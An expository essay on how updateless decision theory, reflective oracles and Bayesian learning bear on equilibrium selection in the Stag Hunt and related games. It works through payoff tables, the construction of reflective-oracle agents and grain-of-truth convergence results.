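# Updateless Decision Theory and Reflective Oracles in the Stag Hunt and Other Coordination Games

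## The Stag Hunt and the decision theories applied to it

In the Stag Hunt, two players each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and hunting a hare, which either can catch alone. Both do best when both hunt the stag, but a player who hunts it alone gets nothing, so anyone who doubts that the other will hunt the stag has good reason to hunt the hare. Game theorists use the game as a model of cooperation that depends on trust.

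Researchers have applied two formal tools to games of this kind. Updateless decision theory is a proposal that an agent should choose in advance a plan for everything it might observe, and then follow it. Reflective oracles are mathematical devices that let computer programs predict other programs, even when those programs are also predicting them. Both tools bear on how rational players arrive at one stable outcome when a game has several, a question that ordinary game theory leaves open.

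The Stag Hunt comes from a story in the second part of Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). As the John Templeton Foundation's *All the World's a Stag* retells it, early hunters stalk a stag together until one of them sees the chance of a hare, leaves to catch it, and cares very little that his companions lose their prey. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, observed that Rousseau did not say what a hare is worth, what a share of the deer is worth, or whether two hunters might both go for the hare. He found the same structure in David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat, who get nowhere unless both row.

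Skyrms then put numbers to it. Hunting hare pays 3 whatever the other player does, hunting stag together pays 4 each, and hunting stag alone pays 0. With two hunters called Alice and Bob, and Alice's payoff written first in each cell, the game looks like this:

| | Bob plays Stag | Bob plays Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice plays Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Alice plays Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The numbers are utilities. They represent everything the players care about in an outcome, so neither player gets any further reward for being loyal or for doing better than the other.

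### Three equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only their own. To find the equilibria, let p be the probability that Bob plays Stag. Alice then expects 4p from Stag (4 with probability p, and 0 otherwise) and 3 from Hare. Stag is her better reply when 4p > 3, or p > 3/4. Hare is better when p < 3/4, and she is indifferent when p = 3/4. The same calculation applies to Bob, with p as the probability that Alice plays Stag.

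Let p be the probability that Bob plays Stag. If p is above 3/4, Alice's only best reply is Stag, and Bob's only best reply to that is Stag, so the equilibrium is (Stag, Stag), with 4 each. If p is below 3/4, the same reasoning leads to (Hare, Hare), with 3 each. If p is exactly 3/4, Alice is indifferent and Bob is randomizing. Bob is willing to randomize only if he is indifferent too, which requires Alice to play Stag with probability 3/4. The game therefore has exactly three equilibria: both play Stag, both play Hare, or both play Stag with probability 3/4.

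The third equilibrium is a pair of mixed strategies, which assign a probability to each act. Both hunters hunt stag 9 times in 16, both hunt hare once in 16, and in the remaining 6 cases one of them hunts stag alone and gets nothing. Each hunter's expected payoff is 3, the same as hunting hare guarantees. The interpretation of mixed strategies is disputed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) presents both the view that players actually use a randomising device to choose and the view that the probabilities describe an opponent's uncertainty about them.

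### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Choosing among these three equilibria is the problem of equilibrium selection, and two criteria for it select different equilibria. (Stag, Stag) is payoff dominant because it gives both players more than any other equilibrium does. Moving there from (Hare, Hare) would give each player 1 more, so it would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off.

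(Hare, Hare) is risk dominant. In a symmetric game with two acts, this means that Hare is the better reply for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either act. With those odds, Stag yields 2 on average and Hare yields 3. Equivalently, a player loses more by deviating alone from (Hare, Hare), which loses 3, than from (Stag, Stag), which loses 1.

Whether the two criteria conflict depends on the payoffs. If the stag were worth 8 to each hunter, Stag would be the better reply whenever p exceeded 3/8, and a player who knew nothing about the other would hunt it. With payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, the criteria select different equilibria, which makes the game a useful test of any theory meant to select one.

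*The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (Skyrms 2004) applies the 3/4 threshold to large populations in which more successful behaviour spreads. If more than 75 percent of people hunt stag, stag hunters take over, and if fewer do, hare hunters take over. The starting points that lead to Hare therefore cover three times the range of those that lead to Stag, and when individuals occasionally switch at random, the population spends almost all of its time hunting hare. In the laboratory experiments that Skyrms reviews, however, Stag is the most frequent choice in the first round, and with repeated random pairing a group drifts to all Stag or all Hare depending on how it began. People evidently don't start with a rule of playing the risk-dominant act. But these results concern habits and populations, and they take the starting mixture as given. Skyrms writes that when two reasoning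 players meet once, each must change her belief about the other to move from Hare to Stag, and that game theory based on rational choice, as usually conceived, offers no account of how or why that would happen.

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in the Stag Hunt but not in the better-known Prisoner's Dilemma. In Skyrms's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gains 1 by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual cooperation would not be an equilibrium even if the players trusted each other.

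### Playing against an exact copy

Decision theories differ over how an agent should work out the expected result of an act. The difference is clear when Alice plays against an exact copy of herself. Suppose that Alice and Bob are the same deterministic program with the same inputs. Alice then knows that they will make the same choice, so the two cells of the table in which their choices differ cannot occur.

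The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines an act's expected utility as the average utility of its results across possible states of the world, weighted by the probability of each state if one performs the act. The value of this average depends on how one interprets "if".

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, calculated using ordinary probabilities conditional on performing that act. For Alice, playing Stag is conclusive evidence that Bob plays Stag, and likewise for Hare. She therefore compares a payoff of 4 for Stag with 3 for Hare and plays Stag. This requires that she give each act some positive probability beforehand, since otherwise the conditional probabilities are undefined.

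Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Alice's choice does not affect Bob's, even if he is her copy, so she uses the same p for both acts and again compares 4p with 3. If she starts out 90 percent confident that Bob plays Stag, she expects 3.6 from Stag and plays it. If she starts out at even odds, she expects 2 from Stag and plays Hare. Bob is the same program and makes the same choice, so the result is an equilibrium either way. CDT thus allows the good outcome but does not guarantee it. The problem is milder than in the Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, where a follower of CDT defects whatever she believes about her twin and a follower of EDT cooperates.

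In updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent instead chooses what its program returns for a given input. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asked the reader to imagine being a program that knows its own source code and must make this choice. If the program returns Stag, every program that calls it as a subroutine receives Stag. Any logically equivalent program, meaning one that always gives the same output for the same input, also returns Stag when given that input. Bob's program is logically equivalent to Alice's, so when she decides what her program returns, she also decides what his returns. She therefore compares 4 with 3 and plays Stag.

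EDT and UDT agree here because Alice has seen nothing before she chooses. They come apart once there is something to observe.

### Before and after an observation

A policy is a map from each possible observation to an act, or to a probability of each act. UDT is the rule of choosing by what is best from the prior, the agent's beliefs before it has observed anything. In the current version, UDT 1.1, what the agent chooses is the policy as a whole; the earlier UDT 1.0 chose only the act for the present observation. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the calculation as

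EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where f is a policy, E runs over the possible histories of the world, M(f, E) is the probability of history E if the agent implements f, and U(E) is the utility of that history. The agent finds the policy with the highest total and, when an observation X arrives, simply looks up what that policy prescribes for X. Under CDT and EDT, by contrast, the agent first revises its beliefs in the light of X and then picks the best act, as LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out.

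The two procedures often lead to the same choice. Suppose Alice, now facing an ordinary partner, will see whether Bob leaves home with a spear, which he does half the time. He plays Stag with probability 0.9 if he has the spear and 0.2 if he doesn't. Alice has four policies that involve no randomising. Her expected payoff is 3 if she always plays Hare, 2.2 if she always plays Stag, and 1.9 if she plays Stag only when he has no spear. The best policy is to play Stag if she sees the spear and Hare otherwise, which gives 3.3. If she instead saw the spear and then updated, she would also play Stag, since its expected payoff would now be 3.6. An updateless agent therefore still uses evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky insisted on this in a comment on the post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, saying that learning, for such an agent, means reacting to news in the way its earlier self would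 have wanted.

The procedures recommend different actions when another agent responds to the policy and not just to the act. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a card game as an example. Alice draws a card that is High or Low with equal chance, and she may show it to Bob. Bob, who is good at reasoning about Alice and does best by being honest, then states his probability that the card is High, and Alice loses the square of that number in dollars. If she draws Low, showing it costs her nothing, while hiding it leaves Bob at 1/2 and costs her 25 cents, so after the draw she would like to show it. But if she plays that way, Bob will infer that a hidden card is High, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws High. Showing Low cards costs 50 cents on average and never showing costs 25, so before the draw she would want to bind herself to keep the card hidden. An agent using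 UDT keeps it hidden without binding itself first.

Bob acted on his own habits in the spear example, but in the card game his guess depends on what Alice would have done with the other card. Planning ahead has an advantage because of this dependence, which is present from the start in a Stag Hunt between agents who can predict each other.

### Empirical facts and logical facts

The spear is an empirical fact, because Alice had to look at the world to learn it and it could have been otherwise. *A hierarchy of mindreading strategies in joint action participation* (Landes, Howe and Kashima, 2021) tells a version of the story with another empirical fact, in which a hunter glances towards the stag to signal his intention. The paper notes that the glance may be a trick to send his partner off alone.

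Now suppose that Bob is a program and Alice has his source code. Which code she has is again an empirical fact, but what the code returns is a logical fact, meaning that mathematics or source code alone settles it. If the program returns Hare, it could not have returned Stag, just as 7 times 8 could not have been 54. Alice may still not know the answer until she has done the computation.

Standard probability theory cannot represent her in that state, because it gives probability 1 to every logical truth. As Demski and Garrabrant observe, an ideal reasoner of this kind who knows her own source code should already know her own action. Real reasoners learn logical facts gradually, much as they learn about spears, so the question of whether to update arises for both kinds of fact. Logical updatelessness means choosing a policy from a prior that is uncertain about logical facts, and keeping to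 it once they are known. Demski and Garrabrant list it among the open problems of decision theory. The distinction between logical and empirical facts is itself contested. In the discussion under *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, the post's author appealed to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine to argue that there is no sharp distinction. A commenter replied that an agent with a prior over universes and a channel for observations can count its own internal calculations as logical. The commenter's distinction is clear enough to use for programs that play a game with a fixed payoff table.

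Three questions about the Stag Hunt remain. The first is which equilibrium the players reach, since best replies permit both Stag, both Hare and the 3/4 mixture. Two programs can't answer this by running each other's code, because neither would ever finish, and reflective oracles are a way out of that loop. The second is what happens to the equilibrium when an agent has beliefs about its own policy and treats that policy as connected with the other player's. Against an exact copy, this connection raised the expected payoff of Stag from 4p to a certain 4, but most partners are not copies. The third is whether Alice, if she works out that Bob's program returns Hare, should take the hare and her 3 or act on the policy she would have chosen before doing the computation. What UDT and reflective oracles show about this choice depends on what Bob's program would have returned if hers had been different.

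## Best response with a reflective oracle: every Nash equilibrium is possible

Some games pose a worse obstacle than the endless loop that arises when two programs run each other's code, because no correct pair of predictions exists. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates this with Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and access to each other's source code. If the first program plays heads, the second predicts this and plays tails. But the first predicts that and plays tails, contradicting the assumption that it plays heads. Assuming that it plays tails leads to the same kind of contradiction.

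The Stag Hunt has the opposite difficulty, because two pairs of predictions are consistent (both players choose Stag, or both choose Hare). Programs that simulate each other reach neither. A device that lets programs predict each other must work in both games.

Extra computing power of the usual kind doesn't help. A halting oracle is an imaginary black box that correctly reports whether any ordinary program eventually stops. A program with a halting oracle can predict ordinary programs, but it cannot in general predict another program with the same oracle, and two evenly matched players would both have one. One could add a series of stronger oracles, each able to handle programs that use the one before, but then each player could predict only players weaker than itself. Fallenstein (2014), in *Topological truth predicates*, points out that AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal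 learning agent, has this limitation and cannot model a world that contains another AIXI. A single oracle also cannot give correct, definite answers about every program that calls it, because a program could ask the oracle whether it will output heads and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts.

Classical game theory avoids the contradiction in Matching Pennies with mixed strategies. If each player chooses heads with probability 1/2, neither gains by predicting the other. With a reflective oracle, players avoid the contradiction the same way, but the randomness comes from the oracle's answers. In a comment on Fallenstein's post, Paul Christiano dated the idea to a March 2013 discussion with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Christiano and Jessica Taylor worked it out the following month.

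### What a reflective oracle is

Unlike ordinary programs, these programs can flip a coin with any rational probability of heads and can call an oracle, O. A call O(M, p) is in effect a query about whether the program M returns 1 with probability greater than p, where p is a rational number between 0 and 1. O returns either 0 or 1, and M may itself call O.

The oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every p and every program M that halts with probability 1 and returns 0 or 1:

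- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, then O(M, p) = 1 with certainty.
- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, then O(M, p) = 0 with certainty.

When the probability is exactly p, neither condition applies, and O may answer at random with any odds. Separate calls are independent, even when M and p are the same. The probability that O answers 1 for each pair (M, p) therefore describes the oracle completely.

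The freedom to randomise at exactly p prevents paradoxes. Fallenstein and colleagues test it on a version of the liar paradox, the program

M = 1 − O(M, 0.5),

which asks the oracle what it will return and then returns the opposite. Let x be the probability that O(M, 0.5) is 1, so that M returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were below 0.5, M would return 1 more than half the time, and the first condition would require x to be 1. If x were above 0.5, the second condition would require x to be 0. Only x = 0.5 remains, and there the oracle may randomise, so it answers 1 half the time and M returns 1 half the time. As Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, observe, every reflective oracle must treat this program in this way.

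Now consider the program N = O(N, 0.5), which returns whatever the oracle answers. It returns 1 with probability x, and the conditions hold exactly when x is 0, 0.5 or 1. All three answers are accurate because each makes itself true. So the definition determines the oracle's behavior on the liar program but not on N. Matching Pennies resembles the liar program in this respect, and the Stag Hunt resembles N.

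### Why such an oracle exists

The proof that one oracle can meet these conditions for all programs at once begins by treating an oracle as an infinite table of probabilities, with one entry for each pair (M, p) and one for the probability that each M returns 1. For any such table, accurate or not, we can work out which answers would be correct about programs that use it as their oracle. This gives a set of corrected tables. A reflective oracle is a fixed point, meaning a table that belongs to its own set of corrected tables.

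Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees a fixed point under three conditions. The tables must form a compact and convex set, and each table's set of corrections must be non-empty, closed and convex. Also, if a sequence of tables and a sequence of their corrections both converge, the limit of the corrections must be a correction of the limit table. Fallenstein and colleagues verify these conditions and apply an infinite-dimensional version of the theorem, since there are infinitely many programs. Mathematicians usually use a theorem of the same kind to prove that Nash equilibria exist.

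The liar program shows where randomising enters the proof. If we plot the correct answer against x, the graph is at 1 when x is below 0.5 and at 0 when x is above it. A fixed point is where the graph meets the diagonal. At exactly 0.5, the oracle may answer with any probability, so the graph includes a vertical segment that crosses the diagonal halfway up. If the oracle had to give a definite answer there, the graph would jump over the diagonal and there would be no fixed point. For N, the graph steps up instead of down and meets the diagonal three times.

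This argument proves that an oracle exists without giving a way to find it. For small sets of calls, Fallenstein and colleagues also give a constructive method, their Theorem 5.1. Suppose there are n calls to settle, and the programs they name make only calls from that same list, at most B each. Then there is an ordinary game with n(2B + 1) players in which every Nash equilibrium supplies a correct set of answers. For the liar program, n and B are both 1, so the game has three players:

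- The main player earns 1/2 by playing 0. By playing 1 it earns 1 if the copy player plays 0, and nothing otherwise.
- The copy player plays a variant of Matching Pennies against the third player, with payoffs that force it to match the main player's probabilities.

In equilibrium the main player plays 1 half the time, which is the correct value of x.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that computable approximations of the full oracle are possible, though it describes its solution as purely theoretical. Wyeth and colleagues extend the result to programs with more than two possible outputs. In both cases an algorithm produces approximations that converge on the answers of some reflective oracle, but nobody can tell at a given stage how close they are.

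### An agent that makes one oracle call

Fallenstein and colleagues next use the oracle to build an agent that follows causal decision theory. A world program W simulates the agent's environment, calls the agent's program A, and returns an outcome. Another program, W_A(a), models what would happen if the agent's output were a and everything the output does not cause stayed the same. In their example, the outcome is $20 if the agent returns 0 and $15 if it returns 1. The agent should choose the act with the higher expected utility, with utilities scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

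The agent can't estimate these expected utilities by running W_A(a) many times, because the world may contain a second agent doing the same thing. It relies instead on a program E that compares the two acts:

E returns 1 with probability (u(act 1) − u(act 0) + 1) / 2.

Here u(act 1) and u(act 0) are the utilities of the outcomes that W_A returns for the two acts. Their difference lies between −1 and 1, so adding 1 and halving the result always gives a probability. This probability is above 1/2 if act 1 is better in expectation, below 1/2 if act 0 is better, and exactly 1/2 if they are equally good. The agent then needs only one line:

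A = O(E, 1/2).

The agent performs the act corresponding to the oracle's answer. If $20 has utility 1 and $15 has utility 3/4, E returns 1 with probability (3/4 − 1 + 1)/2 = 3/8, which is below 1/2, so the oracle returns 0 and the agent gets $20. According to Theorem 3.1, A maximises expected utility if and only if O meets the two reflective conditions for the call (E, 1/2). When the acts tie, any answer maximises expected utility. An agent with more than two acts compares the first with the second, then the better of those with the third, and so on.

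Several such agents can share a world. Alice's comparison program E_A contains Bob's program, which calls O about E_B, and E_B contains Alice's program. Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees that programs can refer to each other's source code in this way. Each agent still halts after its one call to O, because a call about E_B does not run E_B.

Theorem 4.1 covers any number of these agents. It concerns the game whose payoffs are the expected utilities that the world program yields for each combination of acts. The probabilities with which the agents choose act 1 form a Nash equilibrium of that game if and only if O is reflective on all of their calls (E_i, 1/2). This follows because in a Nash equilibrium each player gives positive probability only to best replies to the other players' strategies, and Theorem 3.1 establishes that for each agent.

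Every reflective oracle therefore makes the agents play some Nash equilibrium. Conversely, for any Nash equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. We can construct such an oracle by first fixing the answers to the agents' own calls so that they produce the chosen equilibrium. A stronger form of the existence theorem then supplies accurate answers to all the other calls without changing the fixed ones. The fixed answers are also accurate, because the strategies they produce are best replies to each other.

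In Matching Pennies, a two-player version of the liar program, the oracle can produce only one equilibrium. Let Alice be the player who wins when the coins match, let act 1 be heads, and let a and b be the probabilities that Alice and Bob play heads. E_A returns 1 with probability b, and E_B returns 1 with probability 1 − a. Alice therefore plays heads for certain if b is above 1/2, and Bob plays heads for certain if a is below 1/2. The only consistent values are a = b = 1/2.

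### Three answers in the Stag Hunt

For the Stag Hunt, let act 1 be Stag and act 0 be Hare, and divide the payoffs by 4 so that they fit between 0 and 1. Hunting stag together is now worth 1, hare is worth 3/4, and hunting stag alone is still worth 0. If Bob plays Stag with probability q, Alice expects q from Stag and 3/4 from Hare. Her comparison program therefore returns 1 with probability

(q − 3/4 + 1) / 2 = q/2 + 1/8,

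which exceeds 1/2 only when q exceeds 3/4. This is the threshold that best replies gave in the original table. Bob's program has the same form, with Alice's probability of playing Stag in place of his own. The conditions hold in three cases:

| Probability that each player hunts stag | Probability that E returns 1 | Answers that O(E, 1/2) may give | Expected payoff to each player, in the original units |
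|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/8 | 1 only | 4 |
| 3/4 | 1/2 | any mixture, including 1 with probability 3/4 | 3 |
| 0 | 1/8 | 0 only | 3 |

These are the three equilibria found earlier, and Theorem 4.1 rules out any other case.

Alice's program is the same in every row of the table, and so is Bob's. Someone with both source codes, the payoff table and unlimited time still couldn't work out whether the two would catch a stag, because the answer depends on which reflective oracle the programs call. When a commenter asked Fallenstein in 2014 about games with several equilibria, Fallenstein replied that the choice among them "gets outsourced to the oracle".

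Fallenstein added that many oracles correspond to each equilibrium, because an oracle also holds answers about programs unrelated to the game. *Forum Digest* (jessicata, 2015), a summary that Taylor posted under her forum name, describes the correspondence as one-to-one. That is true of the answers to the players' own calls, which are their strategies, but Fallenstein's description is correct for whole oracles.

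The oracle's choice of equilibrium need not follow any principle. The same oracle could lead the hunters to Hare when a shared stag is worth 8 to each of them and to Stag when it is worth only 4. Even in the same game, it could lead one pair of hunters to Stag and another to Hare when the pairs' programs differ only by an unused line of code. Programs with different source code are different inputs to the oracle, and its answers about each pair are accurate. An oracle that always selected the payoff-dominant equilibrium would also meet the definition of a reflective oracle, as would one that always selected the risk-dominant equilibrium.

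If Alice and Bob run exactly the same program, there is only one call to consider, but it still has the same three solutions. Unlike an evidential or updateless agent facing its copy, the oracle agent uses the same q for both acts, so two copies can each correctly predict that the other will hunt hare, and hunt hare themselves.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, cooperating always lowers a player's payoff by 1. If the payoffs given earlier are divided by 3 and act 1 is cooperation, E returns 1 with probability (−1/3 + 1)/2 = 1/3 regardless of q. Every reflective oracle then returns 0, and both agents defect. In the same exchange, Fallenstein confirmed that these agents defect and said that this was not meant as a recommendation. Since no reflective oracle can make them cooperate, better outcomes in that game would require a different kind of agent. In the Stag Hunt, these agents can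 already reach the good outcome, but they have no reason to reach it rather than another equilibrium.

### The case for outsourcing the choice

Defenders of the construction say it does more than restate Nash equilibrium in the language of computer science, because it derives something that game theory has to assume. In the classical theory, a description of a game must list all of its players, and the theorist then applies a special solution concept to them. Fallenstein and colleagues object that real players are "no more fundamentally special than rocks or clouds". Their agent receives a world program and works out what each of its actions would lead to. Any other agent in the world is just more code whose output affects the result. Nobody has to tell Alice which parts of her surroundings are players, or that she should look for an equilibrium.

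On this view, Nash equilibrium follows from maximising expected utility. The agents assign probabilities to each other's actions just as they do to the weather, the oracle makes those probabilities accurate, and each agent chooses its best act. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the argument to agents that act over many steps. An optimal policy is by definition a best response to the agent's environment, so if every agent plays one, they are in a Nash equilibrium. The agents also act optimally after histories that never occur, so the equilibrium is subgame perfect, meaning that it remains an equilibrium from every point the game could have reached.

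The same method also fixes other idealised models. *New papers on reflective oracles and agents*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Fallenstein and Taylor worked, describes a companion paper with a version of AIXI that can reason about worlds containing equally powerful agents. A decade later, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still uses reflective oracles for this purpose, because one oracle that can handle questions about its own users replaces an endless hierarchy of oracles. Researchers have also applied reflective oracles to agents that don't know each other's strategies at first and learn them through play. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, said this work let agents converge on Nash equilibria "by their own faculties (rather than by fiat or assumption)".

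This is a real gain for Matching Pennies, where expected-utility maximisers reach the only equilibrium without anyone having to stipulate that they will. The defence is weaker for the Stag Hunt. The derivation explains why the players' beliefs and acts fit together, but "by their own faculties" overstates what the one-shot agents do, since their faculties are identical in the equilibrium with payoff 4 and in the two with payoff 3. One could answer that this is the right result because rationality may require only accurate beliefs and best replies. Two hunters who correctly expect each other to hunt hare would then make no mistake by hunting hare.

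Self-ratification, an older idea in causal decision theory, also leaves the choice between Stag and Hare open, as the oracle does. Fallenstein and colleagues take the idea from the philosophers James Joyce and Allan Gibbard and compare their own conditions to it. An act is self-ratifying if it still has the best expected effects after the agent learns that it will perform that act. In Matching Pennies against an accurate predictor, heads fails this test because an agent who learns that it will play heads should expect its opponent to play tails, while flipping a coin passes. In the Stag Hunt, if the players predict each other accurately, both pure acts pass. News that Alice will hunt stag is evidence that Bob has predicted it and will join her, which makes Stag best. News that she will hunt hare is likewise evidence that Bob will hunt hare too, which makes Hare best.

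### What the theorem takes for granted

Theorem 4.1 depends on how the agents evaluate acts they do not perform. Fallenstein and colleagues require W_A(a) to be correct about the act the agent takes. For other acts they use causal counterfactuals, which change the agent's output but leave the other players' programs running as before, so q is the same in both halves of Alice's comparison. If her model instead linked a change in her act to a change in Bob's, E would return 1 with a different probability and the equilibria could change. The definition of a reflective oracle does not require either model, so the causal one is a separate choice.

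The theorem also requires the oracle calls to be independent. If two hunters followed a single public coin toss, hunting the stag on heads and hares on tails, they would always make the same choice and average 3.5 each. Independent calls can't produce that pattern, because when the oracle randomises in the Stag Hunt, each hunter gets a separate draw, and one of them sometimes hunts the stag alone.

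The most important assumption for the Stag Hunt is that all the players call the same oracle. The guarantee of an equilibrium depends on this shared oracle, which the players never had to agree on themselves. Suppose instead that Alice's oracle is one that leads to Stag and Bob's is one that leads to Hare. Each meets the definition of a reflective oracle for a world in which everyone uses it. Alice's oracle predicts that Bob will hunt stag, so she hunts stag. Bob's oracle predicts that Alice will hunt hare, so he hunts hare. He gets 3 and she gets nothing, although both ran the correct program.

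Wyeth and colleagues, who use reflective oracles throughout their own results, describe the oracle as selecting a fixed point that all the players know. They call the assumption of a shared oracle critical and find it hard to see how to justify it. They tentatively suggest that it might be reasonable for partly cooperative systems, such as members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. For hunters from a common culture, the shared oracle would act as a convention, and hunting hare would be as consistent with the theorem as hunting stag.

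## Agents that learn about each other: convergence without a choice of equilibrium

Players might not need to start with a shared convention if they can learn one from experience. Suppose Alice and Bob hunt every day and each sees what the other does. Each can start with a guess about the other's strategy and improve it over time. The hope is that two such learners will settle into an equilibrium that nobody chose for them.

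In a repeated game, a strategy is a policy that takes the history of play as its observation. Players usually discount later payoffs. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff tomorrow counts for 0.9 of the same payoff today, and one in two days counts for 0.81. In the repeated Stag Hunt, both hunting stag every day is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare every day. Repetition also adds equilibria in which both hunters follow a fixed timetable of stag days and hare days, and any such timetable will do.

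### The grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved the central result about learners of this kind. Each player knows their own payoffs, has a prior over the other's strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule, and plays a best reply to it. If each prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategy the other player actually uses, then the players eventually predict the rest of the game accurately, and their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

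The prior probability of the true strategy can be tiny. Whenever a forecast based on the true strategy is better than the player's overall forecast, that strategy's posterior probability tends to rise. It can't rise above 1, so the two forecasts must eventually converge.

The condition is hard to meet because each player's best reply must be a strategy the other thought possible. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* gives a small example that meets it in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Every strategy in the players' priors cooperates until some day t, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever (t may be infinite). The best reply to any prior over these strategies has the same form, so both players have a grain of truth. They either cooperate forever or eventually defect forever. If the priors also include tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the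 other player's last move, the best reply may have a different form, so a grain of truth is no longer guaranteed.

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that this trouble is common. In many repeated games, if the players' beliefs are diverse enough in a technical sense, each player chooses a strategy that the other was certain they would not use. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, illustrates the problem with two players who each believe that the other chooses every day by tossing a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. In the Stag Hunt, Alice's best reply would be to keep a running estimate of the probability that Bob hunts stag, and to hunt stag herself when it exceeds 3/4. That strategy isn't a daily coin toss, so Bob is wrong about her, and she is wrong about him for the same reason. Nachbar describes each player as acting as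 if certain of being the more sophisticated of the two.

Whether this result applies to the Stag Hunt depends on how patient the hunters are. Nachbar's 1997 theorem covers any game in which neither player has a weakly dominant strategy, if the players are impatient enough. A weakly dominant strategy never does worse than the alternatives and sometimes does better. Neither Stag nor Hare is weakly dominant, so the theorem applies to hunters who are impatient enough. A version for players of any patience adds a condition, which Norman (2022) sets out in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*. The payoff a player can guarantee with a single pure action must be lower than the lowest payoff the opponent can hold that player to. In the Stag Hunt the condition fails because both payoffs are 3, since Alice can always take a hare and Bob can't stop her.

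Norman also argues that Nachbar demands too much of learners. Nachbar's proof gives each of Alice's strategies an "evil twin", a strategy for Bob that would make hers a mistake once she had learned to predict it. If she always hunts hare, a twin could hunt stag every day, so she keeps missing the chance to join him, but he gets nothing from hunting stag alone. Norman requires players to predict only the play that optimising players would produce, and he finds that they can then learn an equilibrium in many coordination games. Matching Pennies remains difficult because the twin there wins money when Alice's strategy is a mistake. Norman's impossibility problems also remain for players with low discount factors.

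### A class that contains its own best replies

With a reflective oracle, even impatient players can have a grain of truth. The relevant class consists of every policy that a randomising program can compute with calls to one fixed oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* proves that this class contains all ordinary computable policies and the best replies of Bayesian players whose priors cover the whole class. Nachbar says his 1997 paper had already shown that, for very impatient players, the strategies of ordinary randomising programs do not form such a class.

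Wyeth and colleagues build the class from a list of all programs that can call the oracle. Some of these programs run forever on certain histories, and no ordinary algorithm can identify them all. The oracle still answers questions about them, and its answers fix a complete set of probabilities for each program's next act, so every program on the list defines a proper policy. A player can find a probability without running the program by asking the oracle whether the probability exceeds 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4, and so on.

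Next, the player needs a prior. Give every policy π in the class a positive weight w(π), with the weights adding up to 1, and let

ζ = Σ w(π) · π

be the average of the probabilities that the policies assign to each sequence of acts. This average is itself a policy in the class. It gives every sequence at least w(π) times the probability that π gives it, so a player who forecasts with ζ has ruled out no policy in the class. Wyeth and colleagues also handle weights that add up to less than 1, which are common in the theory of universal prediction, with a program that consults the oracle about itself.

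The last step is to compute the best reply. The player can calculate the expected discounted total from each act to any desired precision. But no finite precision can show that two totals are exactly equal, so a program that keeps calculating until one is larger may never stop. One call to the oracle solves this, as it did for the one-shot agent. The best reply therefore belongs to the class, so an opponent who forecasts with ζ has given it positive probability.

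Nachbar's theorem does not apply to this construction because the construction violates one of the theorem's assumptions. For every randomising strategy in a player's set, Nachbar requires the set to include a deterministic one that always picks an act the randomising strategy might have picked. Wyeth and colleagues describe a policy for which no such deterministic strategy exists in the class. On day t, the policy queries the oracle about program t, from a list that includes every deterministic program in the class, and does the opposite of the answer. Each deterministic program therefore picks an act on its day that the policy would never pick. Deterministic best replies always exist, but they may lie outside the class, so the players need not be able to predict them.

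### Known games and unknown games

Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian players who know the game converge under Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. The same computable game repeats forever, everyone sees all the acts, and each player uses ζ to forecast the others. With probability 1, play closely resembles an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game from some day on. The 2016 paper had presented this as an immediate consequence of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, but Wyeth and colleagues point out that it gave no proof and wrongly required all players to know that the others were Bayesian.

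If the players don't know the game, a grain of truth is not enough to guarantee convergence to an equilibrium. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* gives an example in which two Bayesian players repeatedly play Matching Pennies without knowing it. The first player, who wins when the coins match, repeats heads, heads, tails. The second always plays heads, so the first wins two rounds in three. Either player could win every round by changing strategy, but each has a dogmatic prior, which gives high probability to a "hell" of zero reward forever if they depart from their present pattern. Neither ever departs from it, so neither finds out that there is no hell, even though both priors give positive probability to the truth.

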